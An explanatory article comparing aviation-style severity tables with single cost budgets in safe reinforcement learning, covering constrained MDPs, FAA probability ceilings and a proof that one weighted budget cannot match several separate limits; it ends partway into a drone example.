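# Severity-graded probability limits and single cost budgets in safe reinforcement learning

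## What a severity table and a cost budget each require

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error and must keep harm within limits. An agent is a program, often the controller of a robot or a vehicle, that acts, observes the result and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Regulators in fields such as aviation limit harm with a severity table. They group outcomes they judge about equally bad into severity classes and set a ceiling for each class, which is the highest probability or rate they will accept. Worse classes have lower ceilings, and a system has to meet all of them. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often add up all the harm an agent does as one number and put a single limit, called a budget, on the total.

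### One robot, two requirements

A robot that carries 100 parcels through an office building in one shift could scuff a wall, break a parcel or injure a person. Its owner might choose the following illustrative figures.

| Severity class | Ceiling: chance of at least one per shift | Points per event |
|---|---|---|
| Scuffed wall | 1 in 5 | 1 |
| Broken parcel | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| Injured person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

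At most one shift in five may include a scuffed wall, at most one in a hundred a broken parcel, and at most one in a million an injury. The robot must meet each ceiling separately, so never touching a wall does not raise its ceiling for injuries.

The single budget uses the points. Each event adds its points to the robot's total for the shift, and the owner limits the average total to, say, 0.5 points per shift. A robot exactly at all three ceilings would average 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 points per shift if it never had two events of the same kind in one shift.

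### The constrained Markov decision process

Both requirements fit into one mathematical frame. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions: for each state of the world, it gives the probability of each available action. The reward measures how well the agent does its job, here perhaps the number of parcels it delivers. A cost is another number, kept apart from the reward, that the agent receives when something unsafe happens. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected costs stay under their limits. With K costs, it reads:

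maximise J_r(π) subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, K.

Here π is the policy, J_r(π) is its expected total reward, J_i(π) is its expected total of cost i, and d_i is the limit on J_i(π). "Expected" means the average over many shifts, so d_i does not cap the total in any particular shift. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, use the term "feasible set" for the policies that meet all the limits.

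The standard reference is a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman, and the idea allowed for several limits at once from the start. The book's publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. Altman showed that the best policy may have to randomise. If the fast corridor breaks a limit and the slow one leaves part of the limit unused, the robot may do best by taking the fast corridor at random on some fraction of its trips.

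A severity table is a CMDP with one cost for each class. For the robot, K = 3, with d_1 = 0.2, d_2 = 0.01 and d_3 = 0.000001, provided that each J_i really does stand for the probability in the table (this takes some care, as will appear). A single budget keeps the three costs but multiplies each by a weight w_i, the number of points in the example, and limits only the sum:

w_1 J_1 + … + w_K J_K ≤ D.

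For the robot, the weights are 1, 20 and 100,000, and D = 0.5. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the designer gets the same result by adding the points at each event or adding the three averages at the end. Either way, the learning algorithm receives one cost.

A single budget is still stricter than a penalty, which subtracts the weighted harm from the reward and sets no limit. A penalty needs careful tuning, and Kushwaha and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee the agent will respect any given limit.

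Papers in the field usually work with one cost. The learning methods proposed in *SGPC* (2026) and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are each formulated with one cost function and one threshold. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts with m costs, then continues with one "for simplicity of notation" and notes that the results extend to several. That is fair mathematically, but it leaves open which harms a user will in practice combine into the one cost. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues mapped 72 papers and found no general definition of risk. They call for a finer treatment that separates, among other things, the type, severity, frequency and timing of harm.

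The choice between K limits and one also affects training. A common family of algorithms gives each cost a Lagrange multiplier λ_i, which is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of that cost. The agent maximises its reward minus these penalties, while the algorithm raises λ_i whenever J_i is above d_i and lowers it when J_i is below. With separate limits, the multipliers change independently, so if the robot breaks too many parcels, only the penalty for broken parcels rises. With a single budget, there is one multiplier λ, and the penalty for class i is λ times w_i. Because the designer fixed the ratio in advance, an injury is penalised 5,000 times as heavily as a broken parcel throughout training.

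### Count, probability and duration

The ceilings in the robot's table limit the probability of at least one event in a shift. A CMDP limits the expected total of a cost, and what that total measures depends on how the cost is defined. If the robot receives a cost of 1 each time it breaks a parcel, J is the expected number of broken parcels. If it receives a cost of 1 for each time step in an unsafe state, such as moving fast within reach of a person, J is the expected time spent in unsafe states. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) treats limits on expected total cost, on expected time in unsafe states and on the probability of ever being unsafe as distinct problems. It lists more than twenty algorithms for the expected total and fewer than ten for any other formulation. It attributes the popularity of the expected total to convenience,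 since expected total cost has the same structure as expected total reward and the same methods handle both.

How far apart are the count and the probability? Suppose that each of the 100 parcels breaks with probability p, independently of the others.

| p for each parcel | Expected number broken per shift | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
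| 0.01 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.994 |

At the top of the table, the count and the probability are almost the same, so limiting one effectively limits the other. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) contains a similar calculation, in which a summed bound of 1 per cent corresponds to a true failure probability of about 0.99 per cent. Further down the table, the count and the probability diverge, because the count keeps growing but a probability cannot exceed 1.

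The probability of at least one event in a shift and the expected number of events agree only if events are rare and don't come in clusters. The expected number equals that probability multiplied by the average number of events in the shifts that have any. Suppose the robot drops nothing in 999 shifts out of 1,000 and tips over its whole rack in the remaining one, breaking 20 parcels. The probability is 0.001, but the expected number is 0.02, which is 20 times as large.

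The error can only make the probability look too high. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is the expected count. A limit on the expected count therefore also limits the probability, though sometimes more strictly than necessary.

A more serious problem with measuring duration is that it doesn't show how likely a shift is to include any unsafe steps. Suppose two robots work shifts of 1,000 time steps. The first spends 10 steps of every shift moving fast beside a person. The second is safe in 99 shifts out of 100, but in the remaining one a faulty speed sensor makes it unsafe for all 1,000 steps. Both average 10 unsafe steps per shift, or 1 per cent of their time, but the probability of an unsafe shift is 1 for the first robot and 0.01 for the second. The cost rate, a common training statistic,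 doesn't capture this difference either. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) calculates it as the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps, which is the share of time spent in an unsafe state when costs are 0 or 1. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) states that high average safety over time is necessary but not sufficient for staying safe throughout a run.

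A designer can still guarantee a limit on probability by making a limit on duration much tighter. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they train humanoid robots and drones. To limit the probability of any unsafe step to δ, they limit the expected number of unsafe steps in the whole run to δ. For the office robot and δ = 0.01, this means an average of 0.01 unsafe steps per shift instead of 10. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The robot with the faulty sensor has exactly the permitted probability, 0.01, but exceeds the tighter duration limit a thousandfold. Mestres and colleagues therefore stress that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent.

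Discounting adds a further gap. Many algorithms multiply a cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a collision halfway through a 1,000-step shift counts for less than 1 per cent of the same collision at the start. Mestres and colleagues derive how much this weakens their guarantee. Under their formula, a discount factor of 0.99 loosens a nominal probability limit of δ to about 1.7δ over 100 steps and about 2,300δ over 1,000 steps. Over 1,000 steps, a nominal limit of 1 per cent therefore guarantees nothing. They show that a tighter limit restores the guarantee but requires more caution.

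Some costs measure none of these three quantities. For instance, *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization* allows a cost that varies continuously with the distance to a safety boundary. Such a cost may well help an agent learn, but nobody can infer a probability from its total.

### Risk as the probability of entering an error state

An expected total cost can exactly equal a probability. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the risk of a policy from a given starting state as the probability that the agent ever enters an error state, which is an undesirable or dangerous state that ends the run. They assign a cost of 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. Each run's total cost is therefore 0 or 1, so the expected total is the probability that it equals 1, which is the risk. The argument requires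 an undiscounted total, because discounting can make the expected total lower than the risk, though never higher.

They aim for the highest reward that keeps the risk under a threshold ω chosen by the user, rather than for the lowest possible risk. They considered a simpler method, giving a large negative reward for each error, but rejected it because the user would not know how much risk remained. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode. The reward is the plant's yield, and putting an explosion that could kill people on the same scale seems inappropriate to them.

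In a small test on a six-by-six grid, where moves went astray 21 per cent of the time, the risk limit ω was 0.13. The policy with the highest value, an average of 0.46, exceeded that limit from two starting squares. The policy with the lowest risk stayed within it and reached 0.442, only about 0.02 lower.

This definition supplies the exact probabilities that a severity table needs, but Geibel and Wysotzki use it with only one set of error states. In their main application, a tank that feeds a distillation column, a run ends in error if the liquid level or either of two concentrations leaves its permitted range. All these violations share one probability limit, whatever their consequences. A severity table needs a separate set of error states and a separate threshold for each class of harm. A scuffed wall should also not end the robot's shift, because stopping there would rule out any injury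 that might have happened later in the shift. The designer can solve this by adding to the state a record of which classes of harm have already occurred and charging cost i only on the first occurrence of class i. Each J_i is then the probability of at least one event in class i, and the CMDP with K limits represents the severity table exactly.

### When the two requirements would be equivalent

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) replaces a limit on the probability of any violation with individual limits whose sum stays below it. Boole's inequality guarantees that the original limit still holds. By the same reasoning, a robot that meets all three of its ceilings causes harm of some kind in at most 21.0001 per cent of shifts. A single budget instead replaces several limits with one.

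Two definitions from Wachi and colleagues help judge whether a single budget can replace the table. One safety problem can be transformed into another if, for every set of limits in the original, some set of limits in the other admits exactly the same policies. The other problem is a conservative approximation if it admits only policies that the original would also admit, though perhaps not all of them. Both definitions concern every admitted policy, not just the best one, which matters because a single budget can match the table's best reward. If the standard duality conditions for CMDPs hold, a designer can get the same maximum reward by using the final Lagrange multipliers for the table's limits as weights and the weighted sum of the ceilings as the budget D. But finding those weights requires first solving the problem with separate limits, the weights change with the building and the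 robot's task, and a policy that breaks one of the table's ceilings may reach the same maximum.

For a table with two or more classes and ceilings d_1, …, d_K, there are generally no positive weights w_1, …, w_K and total D such that a policy satisfies w_1 J_1 + … + w_K J_K ≤ D exactly when it satisfies J_i ≤ d_i for every i. Which policies that break a ceiling does a single budget then allow, and which policies that meet every ceiling does it exclude?

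## Aviation's four severity classes and their probability ceilings

Aircraft certification uses a severity table with numerical probability ceilings, each a hundred times lower than the one for the next milder class. In the United States, the underlying rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers the systems of airliners and other large aeroplanes. The rule states its ceilings in words such as "remote". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the numbers in Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains one way to show that a design complies. Manufacturers may propose others.

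### The classes and their ceilings

Aviation assigns a severity to each failure condition, which is an effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. For example, the loss of wheel braking is a failure condition, and a burst hydraulic pipe is one of several failures that could lead to it. Conditions with no safety effect, such as the loss of in-flight entertainment, have no probability ceiling. The other four classes are as follows.

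| Class | Effect, in brief | Example | Ceiling in words | Ceiling per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; crew can cope easily | A fault forces a routine change of flight plan | Probable | 10^-3 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possibly injuries | The crew loses the warning for another system's failure | Remote | 10^-5 |
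| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, crew too overloaded to work reliably, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries outside the flight crew | A fault kills one passenger but the aircraft lands safely | Extremely remote | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | The crew loses control and cannot recover it | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 |

A probable condition is expected at least once in the life of each aircraft, an extremely remote one a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type, and an extremely improbable one never. The numerical ceilings fit these descriptions reasonably well. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, they fly 60 million hours altogether. A condition at the hazardous ceiling would then occur about six times, and one at the catastrophic ceiling 0.06 times.

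The hourly figure is an average, calculated by dividing the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the aircraft type's whole operating life by the type's total flight hours. For events this rare, this expected count per hour almost equals the probability. The FAA interprets "on the order of" to allow up to twice the stated figure for a major condition and up to three times for a hazardous or catastrophic one, and sometimes more, because data on part failure rates are seldom precise.

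Manufacturers don't need to prove numerically that minor failure conditions stay below their probability ceiling. The FAA regards current airliners as meeting that ceiling if their makers follow accepted industry practice, and it gives the probability range only for reference. For a system whose failure would be minor, the manufacturer mainly has to show that the failure cannot spread to other systems.

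Moving a failure from hazardous to catastrophic lowers its probability ceiling by a factor of 100, but the line between the two classes is somewhat blurred. When the FAA prepared *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanies the circular, the Canadian regulator argued that any death should count as catastrophic. The FAA declined, citing industry practice and the matching European definition. The FAA's draft had defined the "small number" of deaths in the hazardous class as one, but it withdrew that definition after Airbus, Boeing and others called it too restrictive. It noted that manufacturers had drawn the line differently depending on the size of the aircraft, the number of people on board and the size of the fleet, and said it would continue to accept this. Yet the circular defines the "multiple fatalities" of the catastrophic class as two or more, so a fault that kills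 two passengers seems to fit both classes.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The catastrophic ceiling goes back to Concorde. In an appendix to the circular, the FAA traces how the British aviation authority arrived at it in the 1960s and afterwards:

1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10^-6.
2. Hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10 per cent of them, so severe accidents from this source should stay below 10^-7 per hour. The Concorde standard applied this limit to all catastrophic failure conditions together.
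3. Checking that all these conditions together stayed below 10^-7 proved onerous. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 of them and gave each an equal share.

The result is 10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour for each condition. The Concorde standard set no figure for a single catastrophic condition. The authority added the division by 100 when it carried the standard over into its general airworthiness requirements.

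*Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) starts from a different accident rate for the 1970s, roughly four per million hours. A tenth of that, the portion attributed to system failures, is four per ten million hours, and Vincent describes the limit of one per ten million as a deliberate improvement on it. Dividing this limit by 100 gives the same ceiling as in the FAA's account, but there the ceiling keeps accidents from system failures at their existing rate, whereas in Vincent's it cuts that rate to a quarter. In both accounts, the ceiling rests on a rough estimate (10 per cent) and a convenient assumption (100 conditions), so it is less precise than it looks.

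The probability ceilings have stayed the same through several changes to the severity classes. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 with three categories. Its next circular, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), had minor, major and catastrophic conditions, and required the worse major conditions to be rarer than the milder ones. European regulators kept a separate hazardous class throughout. The FAA added one in 2024 but left the values unchanged because it judged airliners' safety in service still acceptable. Vincent reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also planned to apply 10^-9 to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

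### A ceiling for each condition and a ceiling for the class

The 2024 rule limits each catastrophic failure condition separately. The Concorde standard limited their total. If an aircraft has n catastrophic conditions with hourly rates p_1, …, p_n, the two requirements are:

today: p_j ≤ 10^-9 for every j;

Concorde: p_1 + … + p_n ≤ 10^-7.

With 100 conditions or fewer, meeting today's requirement also meets the older one. With 300 conditions, all exactly at the ceiling, the total would be 3 × 10^-7, three times the Concorde limit. An aircraft could also meet the Concorde limit but fail today's requirement. One condition at 5 × 10^-8 would be fifty times today's ceiling, but it could fit within the Concorde total if the others were rare enough.

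The Concorde total is a single budget for one severity class. It combines only outcomes that the authority had already judged about equally bad, so it needs no weights to compare deaths with minor injuries. In 1988 the FAA kept the goal of an acceptable overall level of safety, "considering all failure conditions of all systems", but set no number for it.

Whether an aircraft meets a limit on each condition depends on how engineers count conditions. Suppose a manufacturer calculates that its aircraft will suffer an unrecoverable loss of control 5 × 10^-9 times per flight hour. That rate exceeds the limit, even with the permitted factor of three. If the manufacturer instead listed five conditions, such as loss of control through the flight computers and loss of control through the hydraulics, each with a rate of 10^-9, the same aircraft would pass. Splitting the condition would make no difference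 under a limit on the total for the class, because the rates sum to 5 × 10^-9 either way.

The FAA does not let a manufacturer split one failure condition into several so that each gets its own ceiling. An engineer who calculates the rate of a failure condition has to include every combination of failures and events that contributes to it. In a worked example in the circular, seven combinations can produce the same catastrophic condition on a 2.5-hour flight. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight, or 0.9 × 10^-9 per hour, just under the ceiling of 10^-9 per hour. If the manufacturer could treat them as seven conditions, each could rise to that ceiling and the total could be almost eight times as high.

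Splitting by effect is harder to rule out. Loss of control during take-off and loss of control in cruise could count as one condition or two, because the definition of a failure condition takes account of the phase of flight. Manufacturers settle such questions in a functional hazard assessment, a systematic review of what happens if each function of the aircraft fails or malfunctions. The FAA says this assessment relies on experienced engineering judgement and early coordination with the authority. Preventing excessive splitting therefore depends on the people who review the list rather than on a formula.

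The owner of the office robot in the previous section would face the same issue. The robot's ceiling for injuries was one in a million per shift. If the owner replaced it with separate ceilings of one in a million for injured hands, feet and heads, the robot could injure people about three times as often and still comply. A designer who copies aviation's ceilings into a CMDP has to decide whether each limit applies to a whole class or to a single condition in it. If it applies to a single condition, the designer also has to decide how many conditions the class contains.

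### What the ceilings leave out

The FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals or expectations. The figures help engineers judge the contributions to a hazard that statistics can describe, and meeting them provides some, but not necessarily all, of the evidence a design needs. If experience indicates that a catastrophic condition can occur, a calculated rate below 10^-9 does not make it acceptable.

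Also, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. Suppose one bolt holds a control surface in place, the aircraft is lost if it breaks, and engineers estimate from tests that it breaks once in 10^12 flight hours. That rate is a thousand times lower than the ceiling, but the design is still not allowed. The FAA makes an exception only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure simply would not happen, and manufacturers may not use probability calculations to argue for the exception.

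Some in the industry object to this principle. During consultation on a related rule about how system failures affect an aircraft's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator wanted to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing wanted to include them, and the FAA did, stating that excluding them would reduce safety. The FAA's position seems reasonable because an estimate as low as 10^-12 depends on assumptions that nobody can test directly, and a second, independent safeguard still helps if they are wrong. The single-failure rule fits awkwardly into a CMDP. Limits on expected cost depend on how often a harm occurs, whereas the rule depends on how the harm comes about, so two controllers with identical costs could differ in whether they comply with it.

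Other requirements in the circular prevent manufacturers from using a low average to hide a high risk. The FAA applies this principle to faults that are dangerous only in a particular phase of flight. For example, a fault in an automatic landing system might cause a crash in 5 out of a billion landings. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the probability is 0.5 × 10^-9 per hour, which is below the ceiling of 10^-9. But because the danger exists only during the landing, the FAA has the manufacturer divide the probability per flight by one hour instead of ten. The result is 5 × 10^-9, five times the ceiling.

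Similarly, if an aircraft is certified to fly in cloud, its maker should normally assume a probability of 1 for meeting cloud, and so cannot lower a calculated risk because most flying happens in clear air. But the FAA publishes accepted probabilities for some less common conditions, such as one flight in 100 for a crosswind above 20 knots during take-off and landing.

Hidden faults, which the FAA calls latent failures, have their own limits. The first of the seven combinations in the worked example pairs a hidden fault that has a 4 in 1,000 probability of being present with a second failure that occurs at a rate of 10^-7 per hour. Multiplying them gives 4 × 10^-10 per hour, which is below the ceiling. But an aircraft that already has the hidden fault has a risk of 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the ceiling, unknown to its crew. The FAA therefore adds two limits for such catastrophic pairs.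 The probability that the hidden fault is present must be at most 1 in 1,000, and once it is present, the remaining risk must be on the order of 10^-5 per hour or less. The example breaks the first of these limits, so the design fails even though its average risk is below the ceiling.

The expected cost in reinforcement learning averages over starting states, weather, faults and everything else that varies between runs, and these requirements restrict that kind of average. To follow aviation's practice, a designer would need extra limits on the expected cost in particular circumstances, such as during landing or with a sensor already broken.

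Lesser conditions can also combine into a worse one. If a system failure would be catastrophic without a warning to the crew, losing the warning alone is normally a major condition, with a ceiling of 10^-5, but losing both the system and its warning is catastrophic, with a ceiling of 10^-9. The FAA notes that conditions which are individually minor or major may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination, and it expects manufacturers to look for such combinations across the whole aircraft. Giving a learning agent a fixed cost for each fault would not account for this, because the harm from two faults together can far exceed the sum of the harms from each. The designer has to define the cost by the combined effect on the aircraft.

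### Errors and development assurance levels

The arithmetic so far assumes that engineers know how often parts fail. They can measure failure rates for pumps, sensors and circuits over many years and many copies, but design mistakes behave differently. The FAA defines an error as a mistake by the crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures. A faulty line of code is present in every copy of a program from the first flight, and it produces the same wrong output whenever the same inputs and internal state recur, so a second computer running the same program does not protect against it.

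In 1988, the FAA stated that its probability methods generally do not apply directly to software, because it is not feasible to assess the number or kind of errors that remain after development and testing. It referred manufacturers to a separate industry standard, DO-178A. The 2024 circular still handles software separately, and it also treats numerical estimates of crew and maintenance error rates as infeasible for now.

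For complex systems, aviation relies on development assurance instead. The FAA defines this as all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Severity determines how rigorous this work must be. The functional hazard assessment identifies the worst condition a function could contribute to, and this sets the function's development assurance level. In the current versions of DO-178, the levels run from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Developers at level A must produce more evidence than those at level D, and more of it must be checked independently. Level A does not mean that the software will go wrong less than once in a billion hours, since nobody assigns it such a rate.

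The main obstacle to applying the table to a learned controller is that regulators address development errors through assurance levels and do not accept a probability in their place. A policy that runs on an aircraft computer is software, so if it takes a dangerous action because of what it learned, the cause is a development error. Its hardware can still have a failure rate in the ordinary sense.

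Reinforcement learning produces estimates of how often a policy causes harm, but confirming a very low rate takes an impractical amount of real-world operation. If catastrophes occur independently at a constant rate, a developer needs about three billion hours without one to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 10^-9 per hour. That is around 340,000 years for a single aircraft. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would need only about four months, but the estimate would then apply to the simulated world, which would lack any rare situation that its designers forgot.

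The ceilings for milder classes take fewer hours to verify. By the same calculation, 300,000 hours without an event would support the ceiling for major conditions, and 3,000 hours would support the one for minor conditions. The limits that matter most are therefore the hardest to verify by experience. Development assurance avoids the need to count events, but it poses a different problem for learned systems. It requires developers to state what the system should do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. With a neural network, developers specify the training data or the reward and costs, and training produces the detailed behaviour. How they could trace that behaviour back to requirements is much less clear than it is with ordinary code.

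### Recent guidance on machine learning

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI. The specifications respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety.

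According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), EASA's proposal addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people (level 1) or work together with them (level 2), and it includes supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from collected data. An agent that learns by trial and error and then controls an aircraft without human involvement would go beyond these levels. The proposal is generic, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to fit the framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

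The emphasis on assurance continues aviation's existing approach to ordinary software. Neither EASA's summary nor these press reports mention a maximum failure probability for a learned component, though short accounts of a long proposal could easily omit one. According to its terms of reference, the rulemaking builds on an earlier EASA concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. It is also meant to produce "acceptable means of compliance", the European equivalent of the advice in an FAA circular, so manufacturers can expect practical methods as well as general principles.

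Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have also worked together on a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning (ARP6983/ED-324). They conceived it as a process standard, which suggests it, too, will concentrate on how developers build and check a system. If so, a developer who sets a CMDP's limit for catastrophic harm to 10^-9 per hour would be using aviation's number for a purpose aviation has avoided. The limit could still be a useful target during training, but a certifying authority would also want to know how the developer found and corrected the policy's errors.

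## Turning a severity table into one budget: a worked calculation

Suppose a designer wants to train a controller under aviation's four probability ceilings, but the learning algorithm accepts only one cost. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example applies each ceiling to a whole severity class instead of a single failure condition, and ignores aviation's extra rules on single failures and hidden faults. The controller must then keep four hourly rates, J_1 to J_4, at or below 10^-3 for minor events, 10^-5 for major ones, 10^-7 for hazardous ones and 10^-9 for catastrophes. The designer has to choose four weights and a total budget D that approximate these four limits as closely as possible.

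### Equal weights

The simplest choice is to count every event as 1 and limit J_1 + J_2 + J_3 + J_4. For a controller exactly at all four ceilings to pass, D must be at least their sum, which is 0.001010101. Minor events make up 99 per cent of that sum. A controller that never causes a minor, major or hazardous event could therefore stay within the budget while causing a catastrophe about every 990 flight hours, roughly a million times the permitted rate. If the regulator made the catastrophic ceiling a thousand times stricter, D would fall by less than one part in a million.

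The designer could instead set D = 10^-9, so that catastrophes alone cannot exceed their ceiling, but the same limit would then apply to every other event. Minor events, which the table allows once in a thousand hours, could happen at most once in a billion hours, a million times less often. An aircraft that flies 60,000 hours could expect up to 60 minor events under the table. Under this budget, a thousand such aircraft could expect at most 0.06 in total, which a controller could probably achieve only by not flying.

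### Inverse-ceiling weights

A better choice is to divide each rate by its ceiling before adding:

J_1/10^-3 + J_2/10^-5 + J_3/10^-7 + J_4/10^-9 ≤ D.

Each weight is one divided by the class's ceiling, so each term is the share of that ceiling the class uses. With these inverse-ceiling weights, a catastrophe counts a million times as much as a minor event.

With D = 1, the four shares together cannot exceed 1, so no class can exceed its ceiling. But this budget also excludes a controller that causes events in every class at half the ceiling rate, because its shares total 2, even though it is twice as safe as the table requires. With D = 4, every controller that meets the table passes, because four shares of at most 1 add up to at most 4. However, a controller that causes no other events could then cause catastrophes at 4 × 10^-9 per hour, four times their ceiling.

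| D | Highest rate one class can reach | Share of all four ceilings a controller can use at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its ceiling | 25% |
| 2 | Twice its ceiling | 50% |
| 4 | Four times its ceiling | 100% |

Four times the ceiling is much better than a million times, and it's not far outside the factor of three that the FAA tolerates for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. The designer could also leave out minor conditions, since they need no numerical proof, and a budget for the other three classes would let each reach only three times its ceiling. A designer who can use only one cost should therefore choose these weights. But if the loose budget uses up the FAA's tolerance, none is left for errors in the failure data, and for major conditions the tolerance is only a factor of two.

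### Why no other weights do better

With two classes, the problem can be drawn on a graph with the rate of the milder class on the horizontal axis and the rate of the worse class on the vertical axis. The table allows every point in a rectangle whose far corner is where both rates equal their ceilings. A single budget allows every point in a triangle bounded by the axes and a sloping straight line. Changing the weights tilts the line and changing D moves it outwards or inwards, but the line stays straight. If the triangle contains the whole rectangle, it also extends beyond the rectangle along both axes. If the triangle lies inside the rectangle, it leaves out the far corner.

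The mismatch grows with the number of classes. With inverse-ceiling weights and D = 1, the budget covers half of the rectangle for two classes but only 1/24 of the four-dimensional box for four. With four classes and D = 4, it covers the whole box and a region outside it almost ten times the box's size. These figures compare volumes of rate combinations, not numbers of policies, and some combinations may be impossible to reach in a real task.

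A short proof shows that the numbers in the table above are the best possible. Take any positive weights w_1, …, w_K and any total D, and define two quantities:

- f is the largest share of every ceiling that a policy can use at once and still pass, so f × (w_1 d_1 + … + w_K d_K) = D.
- R is the worst overrun, meaning the largest multiple of its ceiling that any class can reach while the others stay at zero. Class i alone can reach the rate D/w_i, which is D/(w_i d_i) times its ceiling.

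Since R is the largest of these multiples, D/(w_i d_i) ≤ R for every class, and so w_i d_i ≥ D/R. Adding this up over all K classes gives w_1 d_1 + … + w_K d_K ≥ K × D/R. By the definition of f, the left side equals D/f. Hence D/f ≥ K × D/R, which simplifies to

R ≥ K × f.

A budget that accepts the whole table has f of at least 1, so its worst overrun, R, is at least K. A budget that never lets any class exceed its ceiling has R of at most 1, so it excludes every policy whose rates all exceed 1/K of their ceilings. R equals Kf only if w_i d_i is the same for every class, which means the weights are inversely proportional to the ceilings. A weight of zero would be worse still, because it would leave that class with no limit. The proof assumes that a policy could cause one class of harm without the others, and that K times each ceiling is a possible rate.

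Other weights can be reasonable if the designer considers some overruns worse than others. If the budget is exactly used up when every class is at its ceiling, the shares w_i d_i/D add up to 1, so tightening the limit on one class loosens it for the rest. To keep catastrophes below 1.25 times their ceiling, for example, the designer must give them an 80 per cent share. If the other three classes divide the remaining 20 per cent equally, each of them can reach 15 times its ceiling. This may be acceptable for minor events, but less so for hazardous events, which can include a death.

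The office robot's budget of 0.5 points per shift, with weights of 1, 20 and 100,000, lets scuffed walls and broken parcels each reach 2.5 times their ceiling and injuries reach 5 times theirs. Injuries therefore have the loosest limit relative to their ceiling, despite having the largest weight. Inverse-ceiling weights of 5, 100 and 1,000,000, with a budget of D = 3, would have limited each class to 3 times its ceiling.

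The old Concorde limit on all catastrophic failure conditions together also fits the formula. Under that limit, with 100 conditions, one of them could reach 100 times today's ceiling.

Operations researchers have studied replacing many limits with one weighted sum since the early days of integer programming, and they call the result a surrogate constraint. Müller, Muñoz and colleagues (2022), in *On generalized surrogate duality in mixed-integer nonlinear programming*, note that the new problem allows every solution the original allowed if the weights are non-negative and D is the weighted sum of the original limits. They want a bound on the best achievable value and nobody will carry out the solution, so it does no harm if the solution breaks the original limits. In one of their examples, the true minimum is −0.37 and the best single constraint gives a close bound of −0.38. In reinforcement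 learning, the solution is the policy that the robot or aircraft will follow, so a nearly correct value does not make up for a policy that breaks a ceiling.

Müller and colleagues also study several weighted sums, an option between a single limit and K separate limits. For the aviation table, a designer could put minor and major events in one budget and hazardous and catastrophic events in another. If each event's weight is the inverse of its ceiling and each budget totals 2, the worst overrun falls from four times the ceiling to twice.

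### A drone with three routes

The argument so far concerns what a budget permits. To see what a reward-maximizing learner will do with that budget, consider a delivery drone that chooses one of three routes for each trip.

| Route | Reward per trip | Probability of a scrape | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alley | 8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Motorway | 10 | 0 | 0.02 |

The ceilings are 0.1 scrapes and 0.001 crashes per trip. Let a be the share of trips through the alley and m the share along the motorway, with the rest on the safe route. The average reward is 5 + 3a + 5m, the scrape rate is 0.2a and the crash rate is 0.02m.

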